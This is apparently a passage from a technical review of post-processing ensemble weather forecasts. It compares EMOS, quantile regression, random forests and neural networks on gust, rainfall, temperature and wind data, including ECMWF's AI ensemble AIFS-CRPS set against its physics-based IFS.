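Post-processing corrects these errors by comparing past ensembles with the weather that followed at a station. The standard method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a regression to a normal distribution whose spread changes from day to day. Write m for the mean of the members and s for their standard deviation. Then

centre = a + b · m

variance = c + d · s²

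The forecaster chooses the four coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS over past days. The first formula corrects the bias. In the second, c is the uncertainty that remains when all members agree, and d sets how much weight to give their spread.

Suppose a corrected temperature forecast is a normal distribution whose mean is 0.5 plus 0.95 times the ensemble mean, and whose variance is 1 plus 1.5 times the ensemble variance. If the ensemble members average 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the corrected 80% interval runs from 17.5 to 21.5 °C. If the standard deviation is 3 °C, it runs from 14.6 to 24.4 °C. For wind speed, forecasters usually cut the distribution off at zero or choose a skewed one.

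Quantile regression does not assume a shape for the forecast distribution. Kocsis and Baran estimate 50 quantiles, using the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the raw ensemble as inputs. The effect of each input follows a smooth curve instead of a straight line, and constraints keep the estimated quantiles in order. The model has far more coefficients than EMOS, so they pool data from stations with similar weather and similar forecast errors.

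Quantile regression forests and neural networks can use many more inputs. A network can output the parameters of a distribution, a list of quantiles or the coefficients of a Bernstein curve.

### Wind gusts on the same data

Schulz and Lerch trained most of these methods on forecasts from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on forecasts from 2016, made up to 21 hours ahead. They did not include linear quantile regression. The first two corrections in the table use only the gust forecasts, or statistics computed from them, while the others also use forecasts of up to 60 other variables, such as pressure and cloud cover. All of the assumed distributions are logistic (similar to the normal, with slightly fatter tails) and cut off at zero. The intervals should contain 90.5% of outcomes.

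| Method | CRPS (m/s) | Interval width (m/s) | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw ensemble | 1.33 | 2.85 | 47.9% |
| Shift and stretch each member | 0.97 | 6.10 | 90.8% |
| EMOS | 0.95 | 5.94 | 92.5% |
| EMOS with more inputs (boosted) | 0.88 | 5.24 | 91.0% |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.87 | 5.41 | 91.4% |
| Network, assumed distribution | 0.84 | 5.05 | 91.5% |
| Network, Bernstein curve | 0.84 | 4.94 | 90.4% |

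Simple EMOS achieves most of the improvement. Extra inputs improve the forecasts further, and a network that can combine them freely improves them a little more. The two networks tie, so the type of output hardly matters. Schulz and Lerch also tried logistic, normal and extreme-value distributions in EMOS and found only small differences.

A network was the best method at 162 of the 175 stations. Most of the other 13 are in mountains or near the coast, where a model fitted to a single station may have an advantage.

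Many places have no weather station. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, trained methods on 70% of a set of German stations and forecast temperature and wind speed both at those stations and at the rest. No method was best across both variables, both groups of stations and every measure.

### Rain and the limits of trees

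Rain is harder to fit with a standard distribution. Many periods are completely dry, and the wet ones range from drizzle to floods. A normal distribution would put probability on negative rainfall, so EMOS needs a family with a lump of probability at zero. The family's tail must also fit heavy rain. The commonly used gamma distribution has a tail that falls off exponentially, but heavy rain over a few hours may have a fatter one.

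A forest does not require these choices because its forecast is a weighted list of past outcomes. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow gives equal weight to ten past cases, of which six were dry and the other four had 0.4, 1.5, 4 and 12 millimetres of rain. The chance of a dry day is then 60%, the median is 0 and the 0.9 quantile is 4 millimetres.

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017), in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*, compared quantile regression forests with EMOS on six-hour rainfall at 87 French stations, about two days ahead. The raw ensemble had a CRPS of 0.469. EMOS scored 0.422 to 0.429, depending on the distribution family, and a quantile regression forest scored 0.421. The estimation error of each score is up to 0.006, so the forest did no better than the best EMOS version. A forest that splits the data with a rule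 designed for quantiles scored 0.413. The evidence here is that distribution-free methods match well-chosen families without anyone having to choose one, though a clear gain in accuracy is harder to show.

A forest cannot forecast more rain than the highest past outcome. If a station's wettest six hours on record brought 38 millimetres, the forecast cannot exceed that, even if every member of the ensemble predicts 60. Taillardat and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution to the forest's output, which behaves like a gamma distribution for light rain and a Pareto distribution for heavy rain. This improved the CRPS from 0.421 for the ordinary forest to 0.414, and gave a better trade-off between hits and false alarms for forecasts of more than 15 millimetres. Météo-France uses a forest with a fitted tail operationally for rainfall, according to *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the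 Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024).

The forest lost much of its skill for gusts above 30 metres per second. So did boosted EMOS, which has no ceiling on the values it can forecast, so part of the problem is that few past cases are that extreme. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) notes that neural networks have improved wind speed forecasts mainly at low to medium speeds. To improve forecasts of extremes, it tries training losses that give them more weight and distributions with heavier tails.

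### Quantiles from a single forecast

Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, and many weather services also issue a single deterministic forecast. Landry, Charantonis and Monteleoni (2024) turned such forecasts into temperature distributions in *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning*. They used forecasts from Canada's global model, one to ten days ahead, at 1,066 stations in Canada and the United States, training on data from 2019 and 2020 and testing on 2021.

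The baseline was a normal distribution around the bias-corrected forecast, with a width based on past errors at the same station, horizon and time of year. Its CRPS was 1.921 °C. The table compares linear models and neural networks with three kinds of output. The last two columns are pinball losses for the networks.

| Output | CRPS, linear | CRPS, network | Loss at 0.05 | Loss at 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
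| Normal distribution | 1.700 | 1.633 | 0.335 | 0.301 |
| 32 quantiles | 1.897 | 1.635 | 0.323 | 0.295 |
| Bernstein curve | 1.852 | 1.622 | 0.320 | 0.291 |

Linear quantile regression barely beat the baseline. It had separate coefficients for every station, horizon and starting hour, with at most 600 past forecasts to estimate each set. The networks shared their parameters across all stations and horizons, and their output type made almost no difference to the CRPS. In the tails, quantiles and Bernstein curves had a 2% to 4% lower loss than the normal distribution. All the networks did much worse during the Texas cold wave of February 2021, which was outside the range of the training data.

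A single forecast cannot fully replace an ensemble. In a separate test on forecasts one and two days ahead, accuracy rose sharply when the network received a second ensemble member, and each additional member helped less.

Later work has applied the idea to AI weather models, many of which also produce single forecasts. *Improving Predictions of Convective Storm Wind Gusts through Statistical Post-Processing* (2025) derives gust distributions for Switzerland from Huawei's Pangu-Weather model. For rainfall over Africa, *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) suggests that correction may improve single forecasts as much as it improves ensembles. The ensembles could still be more accurate after correction, because they may be more accurate before it.

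### AI models that produce samples

ECMWF has run an AI ensemble, AIFS-CRPS, operationally alongside its physics-based IFS since 1 July 2025. Kocsis and Baran report that AIFS-CRPS produces forecasts ten times faster than the IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

Its developers trained it on the sample form of CRPS, which is the members' average distance to the outcome minus half their average distance from each other. If the outcome is 20 °C, two members at 18 and 22 have a loss of 2 − ½ · 4 = 0, while two members both at 18 have a loss of 2. Training therefore rewards members for differing from each other as well as for being close to the outcome.

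The result is a set of possible weather maps and not a list of quantiles, which changes what users can do:

- They can answer questions about several places or hours at once, such as the total output of ten wind farms, by computing the total for each member.
- They have to estimate the quantiles themselves. With 50 members, the 0.99 quantile lies beyond the highest one, so it needs a tail formula or more members. AI models can produce more members cheaply.
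- They still have to correct the forecasts for their location. AIFS-CRPS learned from a gridded reconstruction of past weather, not from the thermometer at a given station.

Correcting each station separately loses the links between stations. Forecasters can restore them by reordering the corrected quantiles, as described earlier, or by shifting and stretching each member, which preserves the order of the members. Shifting and stretching scored 0.97 in the gust comparison, slightly worse than EMOS. Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis (2025), in *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching*, instead train a network to generate corrected temperatures and gusts at 122 European stations together, so it can learn links between stations that the original ensemble lacks.

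### AI against physics in 2026

In a June 2026 study, Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's two ensembles before and after correction. They looked only at wind speed 10 metres above the ground, forecast 1 to 15 days ahead at 9,246 stations worldwide. For each forecast date, they fitted EMOS and quantile regression to data from the preceding 60 days. The scores cover 13 September to 30 November 2025.

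Both raw ensembles scored worse than a simple forecast made from each station's 50 most recent observations. After correction, both beat it significantly up to day 11. The table shows how much higher or lower the CRPS of the AI ensemble was than that of the physics-based one.

| Forecast | Day 1 | Day 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 4.6% higher | 3.7% higher |
| After EMOS | 2.7% higher | 0.1% lower |
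| After quantile regression | 2.8% higher | 0.0% |

Correction removed most of the AI model's disadvantage against the IFS, and after the first few days the remaining difference was mostly not significant. Part of the gap before correction may come from resolution, since the AI model's grid cells are about 30 kilometres wide and those of the IFS about 9. At every horizon, the corrected AI forecasts were significantly better at more tropical stations than the corrected IFS forecasts were.

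EMOS had a lower CRPS than quantile regression for the first week, but the difference was significant only up to day 3 or 4. Quantile regression was better calibrated. It also had a lower pinball loss at level 0.05 at every horizon, and at level 0.95 after day 7. This is probably because EMOS needs so little data that each station can have its own model, but the distribution shape it assumes fits the tails less well.

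The test covers 79 days of one season, and ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, so the exact gaps may already be out of date.

### How weather services produce probabilities and percentiles

Warnings depend on thresholds, so weather services often convert ensembles into probabilities of exceeding a threshold. Each of these probabilities corresponds to a quantile. For example, if the probability of a gust above 33 knots is 10%, the 0.9 quantile of gust speed is 33 knots.

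The UK Met Office's operational system, IMPROVER, calculates the share of ensemble members above each threshold and averages these shares across several weather models. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses IMPROVER with 41 temperature thresholds from −10 to 30 °C and interpolates between them to get percentiles. If the probability of exceeding 6 °C is 12% and the probability of exceeding 7 °C is 4%, the 0.9 quantile is 6.25 °C.

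In one study, blending the Met Office ensemble with AIFS-CRPS beat either one alone at every horizon from one to five days. Blending the Met Office ensemble with the IFS worked about as well, while a blend of the two ECMWF systems was mostly worse. The AI model learned from data that ECMWF created with the IFS, so the two have similar errors. Correcting the AI ensemble helped about as much as correcting a physics-based one. Correcting the blend a second time helped again, as expected when averaging the probabilities of forecasts that are already calibrated.

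According to *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), the German weather service's MOSMIX product gives corrected values for 5,400 locations, and its WarnMOS system gives the probabilities of exceeding set thresholds. WarnMOS's lowest gust threshold is 25 knots, so on a calm day the probabilities are all close to zero and percentiles can't be recovered from them. Météo-France's random forests with a fitted tail give a rainfall percentile at any level.

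Primo and colleagues describe the trade-off between fitting a separate model for each threshold and forecasting the full distribution. A model built for one threshold will probably be more accurate there, but separate models can assign a higher probability to gusts above 33 knots than to gusts above 27 knots. This is the equivalent of quantile crossing, and it cannot happen with a full distribution.
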